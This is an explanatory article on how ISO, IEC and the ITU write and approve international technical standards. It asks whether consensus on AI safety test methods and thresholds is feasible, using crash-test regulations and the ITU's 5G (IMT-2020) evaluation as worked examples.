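# International technical standards for AI safety testing

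## What an international technical standard is, and who writes them

A technical standard is a written agreement about how to make, do or measure something. Standards fix the size of a shipping container, the signals a phone exchanges with a mast, and how a laboratory measures the strength of steel. Most standards are voluntary. Three Geneva-based organisations publish many of the best-known international ones: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). All three now write standards on artificial intelligence.

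ISO/IEC Guide 2, the common vocabulary of ISO and IEC, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. The document must be for "common and repeated use", so a specification for a single purchase does not count. Consensus requires general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of those concerned, but it does not require unanimity.

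Büthe and Mattli define a standard more broadly, as any rules that expert bodies set, in law or in practice, for the quality or performance of a product. This definition, which the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi cite in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, also counts industry consortia and open-source communities as standard-setters. Roberts and Ziosi keep to the ISO/IEC definition because the broader one covers too many kinds of document to study together. The choice matters more than usual for AI because companies and government institutes already publish a good deal of testing guidance that has never gone through a recognised standards body.

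Unlike a law, a standard does not bind anyone by itself. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules (*Directives, Part 2*, 2018 edition), a document must not contain statutory requirements, but legislation or a contract that refers to it can oblige people to follow it. ISO's 1976 vocabulary used a separate term, "technical regulation", for a regulation that contains or refers to a standard or a technical specification. It also distinguished "company standard", a common use of the word "standard" that may not satisfy its definition. An AI developer's own policy for testing its models is a company standard in this sense, since the developer wrote it alone and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

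A standard is a decision, whereas a scientific finding is right or wrong regardless of who agrees with it. This distinction is less obvious because, according to a note to the ISO/IEC definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Researchers can measure how far a chest can compress before ribs break, but a country still has to decide how many broken ribs to tolerate.

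### Test method and acceptance threshold

Crash tests illustrate that difference. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, runs a frontal test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 56.3 km/h with instrumented dummies in the front seats. One of its reports lists a threshold and a result for each measurement. The driver dummy's head injury score, which engineers calculate from the acceleration of the head, was 216, and the threshold was 700. The crash compressed the dummy's chest by 21 mm, and the threshold was 63 mm.

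The barrier, speed, dummies, sensors and head score formula make up the test method, which is the prescribed procedure a laboratory uses to measure a property. The method produces a number. Judging whether that number is good enough requires an acceptance threshold, which is the result a product must reach, or must not exceed, to pass.

People can agree on a test method and still disagree about the threshold for passing. UN Regulation 137 is a technical regulation, not a standard, but the same distinction applies. It prescribes a frontal crash test at 50 km/h against a full-width rigid barrier, with a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman in the passenger seat. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the draft discussed at a December 2014 meeting limited chest compression to 42 mm. Japan's expert wanted 34 mm for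 the small female dummy, while the expert from OICA, the carmakers' international association, defended 42 mm as the more balanced figure.

The UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations settled the matter by adopting both limits, one after the other. According to the vehicle-safety researcher Seidl, it passed the regulation in November 2015 together with an amendment that would tighten the limit later. The amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to the new Regulation* (2015), lowered the limit for the small dummy to 34 mm, with a transition date of 1 September 2020. Thirty-nine parties voted for it and none against. A crash test that records 38 mm on the passenger dummy therefore meets the original limit but not the later one.

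The American and UN tests also show the problem with having two methods. A car hits the barrier with about 27% more energy at 56.3 km/h than at 50 km/h. An engineer cannot compare an American result directly with the UN limit, and cannot tell from the driver thresholds alone (63 mm and 42 mm) which test is harder to pass.

A test's method and its threshold cannot be completely separated. In a crash test, for example, the choice to put a dummy the size of a small woman in the passenger seat is part of the method, but it affects whom the test protects. People who disagree about values can therefore end up arguing about procedure. The separation is still useful, and ISO/IEC rules build on it. Where a test method suits several types of product, the committee must write a document on the method alone, and each product standard then refers to it.

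Under the same rules, every requirement must be objectively verifiable, and phrases such as "sufficiently strong" are not allowed. A committee may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless it knows a test method that can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Read strictly, these rules exclude a clause saying that an AI model "shall be safe", because someone must first work out what to measure and how.

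### The organisations

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany. ISO covers almost every subject outside electrical engineering and telecommunications. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and its members are national committees. In both organisations, company engineers do much of the drafting, but they take part through a national body, which casts the vote. The two organisations have long worked under a joint rulebook with separate supplements, and ISO (2026) announced a single common edition that was to take effect on 5 October 2026.

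ISO and IEC pool their work on information technology in a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes their AI standards. In 2025 SC 42 had 48 participating members (national bodies that take an active part and vote), according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025).

The ITU is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also take part. *Technical standards for upcoming technologies* (Digital Regulation Platform, 2025) describes three sectors: ITU-R manages the radio spectrum and sets requirements for mobile technologies such as 5G, ITU-T writes standards for networks, and ITU-D works on closing the digital divide. Study groups of public and private representatives prepare the ITU's standards, which it calls Recommendations.

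These membership rules matter when a subject becomes political. A government that dislikes a draft has its own seat at the ITU, but at ISO it must work through its national standards body, which in many countries is a private association with its own members to satisfy.

Regional bodies write a large share of technical standards. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is an independent, not-for-profit organisation that develops standards and promotes standardised testing procedures. It is also one of the seven partner organisations in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which wrote the main 5G specifications. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, was set up in 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to the ITU. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE),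 a professional association with more than 460,000 members, is separate from these bodies and publishes its own AI standards.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that make things work together from standards that deal with harm to others, such as pollution. The first kind hardly needs enforcing, because companies gain directly from adopting it. Trains cannot run on track of the wrong gauge, for example, and a phone maker that ignores the radio specification cannot sell its phones. Companies usually need pressure from the law, customers or concern for their reputation to adopt the second kind, which includes AI safety tests. Except for open-source models, one company's model rarely has to work with another's, so companies have little technical reason to adopt the same tests.

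The strongest pressure to follow a standard comes from laws that refer to it. The law sets a general duty and the standard supplies the technical detail, so the regulator doesn't have to write it. The European Union has a well-developed version of this system. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the part of the EU's AI Act that deals with high-risk systems. Once the Commission has accepted such a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show in another way that it meets those requirements. Many of the European drafts are based on ISO and IEC texts, but *AI governance and standards* (International Chamber of Commerce, 2025) points out that international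 standards that the European bodies have not adopted remain voluntary in Europe.

A ministry or a large company can have a similar effect by writing a standard into its purchasing contracts, since suppliers who want the business will comply. The Chamber, which represents businesses, wants governments to do this with existing standards instead of inventing new requirements. Roberts and Ziosi expect private buyers to have less influence in AI. In some industries, a few dominant purchasers can force all their suppliers to get certified, but developers sell general-purpose models across so many sectors that no group of customers has that much power.

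Trade law gives governments another reason to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, countries should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, so that national rules don't become a disguised form of protectionism. However, Article 2.4 makes a broad exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy objective. Roberts and Ziosi observe that national rules diverge in practice as a result. Countries that disagree about how dangerous a technology is would probably use this exception often.

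All of these routes depend on conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product or an organisation meets a standard. In the lightest form, a manufacturer tests its own product and signs a declaration. In a heavier form, an independent body does the testing or the audit and issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can verify that a company meets them. Such an audit examines the company's procedures and does not establish that any particular model passed a safety test.

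The pressures have so far been weak for AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and heard that adoption was low, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the few exceptions.

### Testing AI systems for safety

AI safety testers run experiments to find out whether a system can cause harm or tends to. One technique is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions with known answers. Testers can use it to compare systems. In red teaming, which is less scripted, people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully or fail, and report what worked. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could give real help with something like breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Such tests mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

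In terms of the crash test, all of these are methods or parts of methods, but they involve more variables than driving a car into a wall. The model runs within a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If two laboratories give the same model the same hacking tasks, but one allows ten attempts and professional tools while the other allows one attempt and no tools, they will probably report different scores even though neither has made a mistake. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers made too little effort to bring it out.

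Governments and developers both benefit when test results are comparable across borders. A government that receives a foreign test report needs to know whether its figures mean the same thing as they would at home, and developers would like to test once instead of once per country. The International Chamber of Commerce complains that standards bodies already define AI risks, robustness and safety with different terms and methodologies, though it concedes that nobody yet knows whether these inconsistencies will lead to significant differences in practice. The Chamber has a clear interest in lower compliance costs, but the inconsistencies it describes would also be a problem for regulators, who cannot rely on each other's tests if they cannot compare the results.

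The standards bodies face political demand to take this on. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called on them to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety. Roberts and Ziosi are doubtful, concluding that the traditional bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave detailed specifications at the leading edge to newer, faster institutions. Their evidence comes from a case study of bias in language models, so it bears only indirectly on tests for dangerous capabilities.

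Consensus has produced common tests for many products. With AI, however, the parties disagree about whether the risk is real, how much harm is acceptable, and who should gain or lose from a rule. Given these disagreements, it is unclear whether ISO, IEC and the ITU can agree on test methods for AI safety, as the ITU and the telecommunications industry did for 5G performance, and whether they could ever agree on the thresholds too.

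## What consensus means and how a draft is approved

A draft ISO/IEC standard first needs consensus among the committee's members, which the chair judges while the committee is still writing. Once the text is mature, the national bodies vote on it, and from then on only the vote count determines whether it is approved. ISO/IEC's rulebook for technical work, *Directives, Part 1* (2026), sets out both procedures.

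### Who decides whether there is consensus

The ISO/IEC definition of consensus requires general agreement without sustained opposition. It also requires the committee to seek to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A committee that ignored a few opponents until they gave up would not meet the definition, even if nobody still objected.

Opposition counts as "sustained" if an important part of the concerned interests expresses it at minuted meetings and maintains it, and if it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. An objection that a delegate raises once and then drops does not count, nor does a complaint that a company makes only to the press.

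The ISO/IEC clause on consensus does not define a "substantial" issue. The term most naturally means an issue that changes what the standard requires or measures, rather than just its wording. In a test standard, many issues would meet that description, since even the number of attempts allowed can affect the score.

"Important" is the vaguest term, because the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are "concerned". It could count countries, companies, users or people a product might harm. The clause doesn't list the interests or set a minimum size.

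The chair judges whether there is consensus after consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. Chairs have no vote and must set aside their national position. For a subcommittee such as SC 42, the national body that runs the secretariat nominates the chair, who needs two-thirds of the votes in the parent committee.

When someone declares sustained opposition, the leadership first decides whether the objection qualifies as such. If it doesn't, they record it in the minutes and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, and opponents expressly have no veto under the rules. If the chair is unsure whether the members agree on a revised draft, the chair may treat a two-thirds vote of participating members as enough.

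Suppose SC 42 were drafting a method for testing whether an AI model can break into computer networks, and only the country that hosts most of the leading AI laboratories objected. Its delegates argue at several meetings that the method exaggerates the danger because it gives the model better tools than ordinary users have. They keep up their objection, and it is substantial because the tools affect the score. The definition allows the chair to decide either way on whether they represent an important part of the concerned interests, depending on what the chair counts. Their country is one of 48 participating members, but they may speak for most of the developers whose models the standard is about.

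The chair could send the draft forward in both cases. The country could then appeal within eight weeks by arguing that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. But an appeal about a draft is admissible only if it raises a question of principle or if the draft's content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

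A country that objects alone will be heard, but it has very little power to stop the draft. Its main leverage is that the standard is voluntary. If the leading laboratories ignored the method, regulators would learn little from it about the most capable models. A prudent chair would therefore probably try hard to accommodate that country, even if this weakened the text.

### From proposal to publication

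The ISO/IEC rules divide a project into seven stages, the first of which is optional.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | The committee explores a subject that may not be mature enough to standardise | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period |
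| Committee | National bodies comment, and the group revises until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The head office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

A proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also commit to sending experts. If only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, the committee can ask the technical management board, which oversees all the committees, for permission to go ahead with fewer than five. This exception could matter for frontier AI, since laboratories in only a few countries build it.

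The experts who write the first draft act in a personal capacity, so national bodies first take formal positions at the committee stage. The committee must respond to every comment it receives. If the draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies usually vote again on a text that can no longer be changed, and any further comments are left for the next revision.

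With the default periods, the three votes and one round of comments take 38 weeks, excluding drafting. A project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months is automatically cancelled, although an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. According to ISO, this single limit replaces several development tracks of different lengths. Roberts and Ziosi describe the earlier system as taking 18, 24 or 36 months, which they consider too slow for many problems with language models.

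The time limit excludes interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method to see whether their results agree. This helps committees writing test standards, but a long trial would be a problem for AI because developers might replace the models before the laboratories finished comparing results.

### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft or final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The total can exceed the number of votes from participating members because every national body may vote on these drafts, including those that take no part in the committee.

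When only participating members vote, a draft in effect needs three-quarters of their votes. If 30 members vote, with 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft has 73.3% support, which is more than two-thirds, but it fails because the 26.7% opposed exceeds one-quarter. If one opponent changes sides, opposition falls to 23.3% and the draft passes.

The two-thirds condition prevents countries that did not work on a draft from getting it approved without enough support from those that did. If participating members split 15 to 9 in favour and 16 other countries all vote in favour, only 22.5% of the 40 votes are against. The draft still fails, because only 62.5% of the participating members support it.

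Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. Suppose one of the eight opponents in the first example writes only that the draft conflicts with its foreign policy. Its vote then doesn't count, which leaves 7 of 29 votes against (24.1%), and the draft passes. If the committee's leadership and a national body cannot agree whether a comment is technical, the matter goes to the management board.

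A government with a political objection therefore has to find a technical way to express it. Roberts and Ziosi describe the same practice throughout standards work, and many of their interviewees doubted that standards bodies are equipped to handle questions of value. The rule keeps diplomatic disputes out of the vote count, but it also turns disputes about values into arguments about procedure.

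Once voting begins, the concept of sustained opposition no longer applies. If all 48 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, the country in the hacking example would need 12 allies to defeat the draft, because more than a quarter of the votes, or at least 13, would have to be against it.

### Documents for when agreement is incomplete

A committee that cannot get a full standard approved can publish a weaker document called a technical specification. This is meant for subjects still developing or drafts that failed to win enough support. It may contain requirements, as a standard does, but it needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote. ISO/IEC set no separate limit on opposition, so the draft that failed with 22 votes for and 8 against would pass as a technical specification with the same votes.

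A drawback of the lower bar is that committees may publish competing specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard. Two groups of countries could each obtain their own official method for the same hacking test, and a regulator couldn't compare the results.

A publicly available specification is for urgent market needs and requires approval by only a simple majority of participating members. The committee can write it or adopt a document that an outside organisation has published, so a consortium's test method could enter the system this way. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or it is withdrawn. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts receive less scrutiny, make it easier for companies to capture the process, and are still slow compared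 with AI development.

A technical report also needs a simple majority, but it may contain only information, with no requirements or recommendations, so it suits disputed subjects. Roberts and Ziosi mention a 2021 technical report on bias in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24027, which treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not directly address fairness. A technical report on safety tests could likewise describe the methods in use without choosing between them. Laboratories could draw ideas from it, but auditors would have no requirements to check.

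### The ITU's two routes

The ITU's telecommunication sector, ITU-T, approves technical texts by a quick route, the "alternative approval process", and texts with policy or regulatory implications by a slower one. Recommendations have the same status whichever route they take. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) contains draft rules for the quick route. These rules revised the wording of Recommendation A.8 without changing the process. ITU (2024) lists a later edition of A.8 under the same title.

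The process starts when a study group or one of its working parties agrees that a draft is mature. Member states and sector members (the companies and other organisations that take part) then have four weeks to comment. If they report no problems other than typing errors, the draft is approved without another meeting. Otherwise, experts revise the text, and it goes to either a second review lasting three weeks or a study group meeting.

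At the meeting, the chair seeks a decision that nobody opposes. If that fails, the draft still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it after consulting their own companies and organisations at the meeting. A single state cannot block the draft under this procedure, but it can ask for up to four more weeks to consider its position. A member with reservations can have a short note about them attached to the Recommendation.

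Many texts suit this quick procedure because governments seldom have a reason to dispute the technical details, though engineers may disagree about them. In October 2025, for example, ITU (2025) announced that Study Group 15 had started the procedure for a revised Recommendation on Ethernet, a common technology for connecting computers.

The slower route, the "traditional approval process", is set out in Resolution 1 of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, the conference that governs ITU-T. Unlike the quick route, it appears not to let a text pass when one government objects. If so, a single government can block a text, which gives it far more power than a single national body has in ISO or IEC.

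The choice between the two routes is therefore worth contesting. Under the quick route's rules, a study group may change a draft at its final meeting. If a member state present then declares that the changed text has policy or regulatory implications, or if there is doubt about this, the meeting cannot simply approve it by the usual quick procedure. According to ITU (2006), a revision that year let states raise this point in case the final changes had introduced such implications.

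An AI safety test could in principle take the quick route. A document that only prescribed how to measure a model's error rate, set no threshold and was not cited in any law would resemble many ordinary ITU texts. A test for hacking or weapons-related abilities would be harder to present as purely technical, because governments treat those abilities as matters of national security. A document with an acceptance threshold would be even less purely technical, because it would define for regulators which models ought to pass.

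Most safety tests that matter to governments would probably end up on the slower route, which would put the country that hosts the leading laboratories in a strong position. That country might need no allies to stop the hacking test on the slower route, but it would need one on the quick route and 12 in SC 42.

### Who takes part and who pays

These voting rules give each country equal weight, but countries and companies differ greatly in how much work they can contribute. At ISO and IEC committee meetings, only the head of each national delegation may vote. Outside organisations can join as non-voting "liaisons" if they are non-profit and have their own consensus process. A single AI company does not qualify, so its staff have to take part through a national body or an association.

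Meeting hosts may not charge participants a fee, and the ISO/IEC rules encourage remote access. The larger costs are travel, experts' time, the national bodies' own spending, and the dues those bodies pay for the head offices in Geneva. A project can last up to three years, and large companies can pay an expert's salary for that long much more easily than charities or small firms can.

One person Roberts and Ziosi interviewed contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Interviewees considered civil society, small and medium-sized firms, and countries of the Global South underrepresented.

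Large companies can also get around the rule of one vote per country. Some interviewees said that multinationals place experts in several national committees, where they can influence each country's position before the international vote. The International Chamber of Commerce similarly complains that some participants, whom it does not name, use standards projects to pursue their own policy or trade interests.

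Not every powerful AI company behaves this way. Interviewees said OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work, partly because they have no tradition of it. Their absence creates a separate problem for safety tests, because they know a great deal about how their models behave and would have to run many of the tests.

This interview evidence does not show how often companies get their way. Roberts and Ziosi chose a varied set of interviewees, not a representative sample, and they note that there is very little public information about who proposes and drafts standards. The ISO/IEC rules make outside checking harder because they prohibit journalists from attending meetings and participants from commenting publicly on what others said there.

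Many countries belong to SC 42, but they seem to participate unequally. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating and 25 observing members; the ITU reported slightly more participating members for 2025. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. Others said that countries of the Global North sent much larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained. The rules partly explain the abstentions. A participating member that fails to vote can lose that status, but an abstention counts as taking part, and the rules encourage countries to abstain when they lack expert advice.

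Abstentions give the remaining votes more weight. If 18 of SC 42's 48 participating members abstained and no outside country voted, defeating a draft would take 8 countries instead of 13. A small group of well-staffed delegations could then block a safety test that most members did not object to.

NIST (the American standards and measurement institute) and the AI Standards Hub have tried to widen access through pilot schemes in which more people comment on drafts and the organisers pass their views to the committees. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them real influence. But other interviewees said broader participation had already slowed the work, because some newcomers could not attend regularly and reopened questions the committee had almost settled.

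## How the ITU set and tested the requirements for 5G

Between 2012 and 2021 the ITU's radio sector, ITU-R, agreed on a test for 5G and applied it to seven candidate technologies. The ITU calls 5G "IMT-2020" and recognises a technology under that name only if it meets minimum requirements. Companies can still sell equipment that fails, because the ITU's standards are voluntary. Recognition mainly helps a technology's supporters obtain radio spectrum. At world radio conferences, governments "identify" frequency bands for IMT technologies. El-Moghazi and Whalley (2022), in *The ITU IMT-2020 Standardization*, point out that identification does not legally reserve a band, although in practice other users, such as broadcasters, usually have to move out of it. El-Moghazi works for Egypt's telecommunications regulator and took part in the ITU's 5G work, so their account draws partly on his observation.

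### Setting the requirements

Work began in 2012, according to International Institute of Communications' *5G radio standards approved by ITU* (2020). ITU-R's Working Party 5D, which is responsible for mobile systems, began with a vision document that described what 5G should be for. It named three uses:

- fast data for phones and computers ("enhanced mobile broadband")
- connections for very large numbers of simple devices, such as sensors ("massive machine type communications")
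- messages that must arrive quickly and almost without fail, for instance to control machinery ("ultra-reliable and low latency communications")

In March 2016, before it had settled the requirements for 5G, the ITU invited candidate technologies and invited outside groups to evaluate them. Its working party finished draft requirements in February 2017. TelecomTV's *ITU agrees on key 5G performance requirements for IMT-2020* (2017) reproduces the ITU's announcement, which lists equipment makers and network operators among the participants, alongside governments, regulators and universities. Companies that intended to build 5G therefore helped to set the thresholds it would have to meet. They had an interest in avoiding thresholds their own designs could not reach, but they also knew better than most governments what was feasible.

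The requirements became Report M.2410. Two companion documents, also from 2017, described what information candidates should submit (Report M.2411) and how evaluators should measure performance (Report M.2412). In October 2017 the working party was still correcting a detail of the measurement guidelines, the range of distances in a model of indoor radio signals, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ITU-R WP5D* (2017).

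M.2410 contains the acceptance thresholds and M.2412 the test methods, although M.2410 also defines what each quantity means. The draft, ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017), contains 13 requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 Gbit/s to the device, 10 Gbit/s from it | A single device uses all the available radio resources, without errors |
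| User experienced data rate | 100 Mbit/s to the device, 50 Mbit/s from it | Dense city; 95% of users must get at least this much |
| Latency (one-way delay in the radio network) | 4 ms for broadband, 1 ms for ultra-reliable uses | One user, very small packets |
| Connection density | 1,000,000 devices per km² | Limited bandwidth and a set quality of service |
| Reliability | 99.999% chance of delivering a 32-byte packet within 1 ms | City, at the edge of coverage |
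| Interruption when a device changes base station | 0 ms | Broadband and ultra-reliable uses |
| Energy efficiency | No number | The technology must let equipment sleep often and for long periods |

The ITU did not change the main figures before it judged the candidates. Its final record, *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision of the IMT-2020* (2020), lists the same values for peak rate, latency, connection density and reliability.

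The conditions matter as much as the numbers. The peak data rate, for example, comes from a formula:

peak data rate = bandwidth × peak spectral efficiency

Spectral efficiency is the number of bits per second that a technology can send in each hertz of spectrum. The ITU required a peak of 30 bit/s per hertz towards the device, so a technology that just meets the requirement needs about 667 MHz of spectrum to reach 20 Gbit/s. With 100 MHz, the least bandwidth a candidate had to support, it would reach 3 Gbit/s, and only if no other device is using the network. The ITU stated that the requirements do not describe how a technology might perform in actual networks. This disclaimer probably made agreement easier, because no operator had to promise its customers 20 Gbit/s.

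### How evaluators test connection density

Under M.2412, evaluators check each requirement by simulation, calculation, or inspection of the written proposal. Connection density and reliability are checked by simulation, and the peak data rate by calculation (ITU, 2017). None of the tests required anyone to build a network, because evaluators judged the design of the technology rather than finished products.

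Connection density is an example of a requirement tested by simulation. The network must support one million devices per square kilometre, or one per square metre, in an "urban macro" environment, which is a city covered by large base stations. According to the Finnish research centre VTT, which simulated a candidate called DECT-2020, a device counts as connected only if at most 1% of packets fail to get through and the delay does not exceed 10 seconds. The delay limit is far looser than the 1 millisecond allowed for ultra-reliable messages, since sensor data is usually not urgent.

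The general rules for these simulations appear in IAFI's *Further Updates to the Working Document Towards Preliminary Draft New Report ITU-R* (2025), a proposal for 6G by an Indian member of the ITU's radio sector. It amends a working document into which the working party had copied the text of M.2412 as a starting point. An evaluator proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Build a computer model of the prescribed network and scatter devices over it at random.
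2. Decide at random, using the prescribed radio model, which devices have a clear line of sight to a base station.
3. Connect each device to a base station by the rule that the technology's developers have chosen.
4. Let the devices send messages, and calculate how fading signals and interference affect each receiver. The model must include errors and repeated transmissions.
5. Record the results, scatter the devices again and repeat until the averages settle.

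The evaluator then compares the result with the limits. With a million devices per square kilometre in the model, the technology passes if 0.8% of packets are lost or late and fails if 1.2% are.

M.2412 fixes the environment and much of the radio model but leaves some choices open. Developers supply the technical details of their own technology, and evaluators may use their own software if they describe their approach and share it with the other groups. The guidelines encourage everyone to use the same software and data where possible and assess several candidates with a single tool. Even so, two competent groups can get different results for the same candidate.

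### Who did the checking

The developers of each candidate had to evaluate it against every requirement. Outside groups could then check all or part of that work. Fifteen groups registered with the ITU, but one withdrew and another never sent a report, which left thirteen final reports. One came from the 5G Infrastructure Association (2020), a European industry body, which looked for gaps in the developers' evaluations and ran its own calculations and simulations.

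These "independent evaluation groups", as the ITU called them, were not independent of the industry. The European group's members included Huawei, Intel, Nokia, Telenor and Turkcell, according to its interim report, 5G Infrastructure Association (2019). Huawei and Nokia had helped to write the main 5G specifications in 3GPP and planned to sell the technology they were checking. The Canadian group's report to the ITU lists addresses at Ericsson, another large equipment maker, for the group's chairman and webmaster.

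This is a weaker outside check than a crash test by a government agency, but it had some safeguards. The ITU had set the thresholds before the deadline for candidates, and groups from several continents used the same guidelines and shared their methods. A group that overstated its favoured candidate's performance would have risked being contradicted by another group.

This safeguard worked less well for some candidates because each group chose which to evaluate. The ITU counted ten relevant reports on 3GPP's main candidate but only two on India's, one of them from an Indian group, Telecom Centres of Excellence.

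The working party then reviewed the groups' findings and the developers' own evaluations, and decided on each candidate by consensus. A candidate had to meet the requirements in all five test environments: broadband indoors, in a dense city and in the countryside, plus massive machine-type and ultra-reliable communications in a city. Developers could combine several radio technologies in one candidate if each met the requirements in at least two environments.

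### Seven candidates and their fates

| Candidate | Relevant reports | ITU decision in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP, new 5G radio combined with a developed form of 4G | 7 | Met requirements | Approved February 2021 |
| 3GPP, new 5G radio alone | 10 | Met requirements | Approved February 2021 |
| China | Used those on 3GPP | Met requirements | Grouped with 3GPP |
| South Korea | Used those on 3GPP | Met requirements | Grouped with 3GPP |
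| India (5Gi) | 2 | Met requirements | Approved February 2021 |
| ETSI and the DECT Forum | 6 | More evaluation needed | Met requirements, October 2021 |
| Nufront | 8 | More evaluation needed | Withdrew, October 2021 |

Every candidate except Nufront's contained 3GPP technology. The ITU found that China and South Korea had submitted technology identical to 3GPP's. El-Moghazi and Whalley interpret similar duplicates in the 4G round as a way for countries to show support for a technology. India's 5Gi was a modified version of the 3GPP design, and the ETSI candidate included 3GPP's 5G radio as one of its two components.

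The ETSI candidate's other component was DECT-2020, a successor to the technology in many cordless phones. Four groups assessed it. Three concluded that it failed the ultra-reliable test, while the fourth thought it passed but could not tell whether it met the massive machine requirements. Nufront's technology was already in commercial use in China. Of the eight groups that evaluated it, six found that it failed in at least one environment, one reached no conclusion, and one found that it met every requirement. El-Moghazi and Whalley write that seven of the eight disqualified it, apparently counting the inconclusive report as a failure.

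The ITU could have rejected both candidates on these results, but it sent them back to the evaluation stage "on an exceptional basis" and let their developers supply more material. According to El-Moghazi and Whalley, connection density, reliability and data rates were still unresolved for the two candidates in June 2021. By August only connection density remained open for ETSI's DECT-2020, while Nufront's candidate still had problems with reliability and data rates. In October the working party agreed that DECT-2020 met the requirements in all five environments. It reached no conclusion on Nufront's candidate, which the developers agreed to withdraw while keeping the right to submit a new one later.

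Nufront's developers had argued that their equipment had been in use since 2016 and had won an award from engineers. El-Moghazi and Whalley find the result odd for this reason, and also find it hard to believe that an organisation like ETSI could not meet the requirements. Neither point is strong evidence against the evaluators. A working installation proves that a technology delivers 99.999% of packets within a millisecond at the edge of coverage only if someone has measured exactly that. ETSI's reputation is weak evidence that a particular design was ready in 2020.

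### India's 5Gi

India wanted 5G to work well in villages, where base stations are far apart and people move slowly. It asked the ITU to make this case, which it called "low mobility large cell", a mandatory part of the rural test. M.2410 includes such a configuration, with 8 km between sites. The rural threshold for average spectral efficiency applies to it, but the threshold for the worst-served users does not. India got at least part of what it wanted into the test before the ITU judged any technology.

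3GPP, however, did not agree to the changes India sought. The Telecommunications Standards Development Society, India (TSDSI), one of 3GPP's seven partner organisations, then amended the 3GPP specifications and submitted the result to the ITU as its own candidate. TSDSI estimated that it had changed only 3 to 5%. One change roughly doubled the maximum transmitting power of a phone, from 23 to 26 dBm, so that the phone could reach a distant base station.

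The power level led to a dispute over the test's assumptions. TSDSI's *Updated submission of the candidate IMT-2020 technology* reports that two issues remained open after a working party meeting in July 2019. One was that TSDSI's rural coverage calculation used different assumptions from 3GPP and M.2412, including a phone with higher transmit power. TSDSI, Nufront and ETSI were allowed to send more information, and in 2020 the ITU found that 5Gi met all the requirements.

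The more serious objection concerned compatibility. TSDSI asked 3GPP to adopt the changes so that phones and networks built to either version would work together. 3GPP refused, saying it had already extended its specifications in ways that conflicted with the Indian changes, and invited TSDSI to submit its proposals through the normal 3GPP process. Indian network operators also opposed 5Gi, because they wanted to buy the same equipment as everyone else. The ITU's evaluation did not test whether candidates worked with one another, so these objections could not count against 5Gi, and the ITU recognised it as an international 5G technology.

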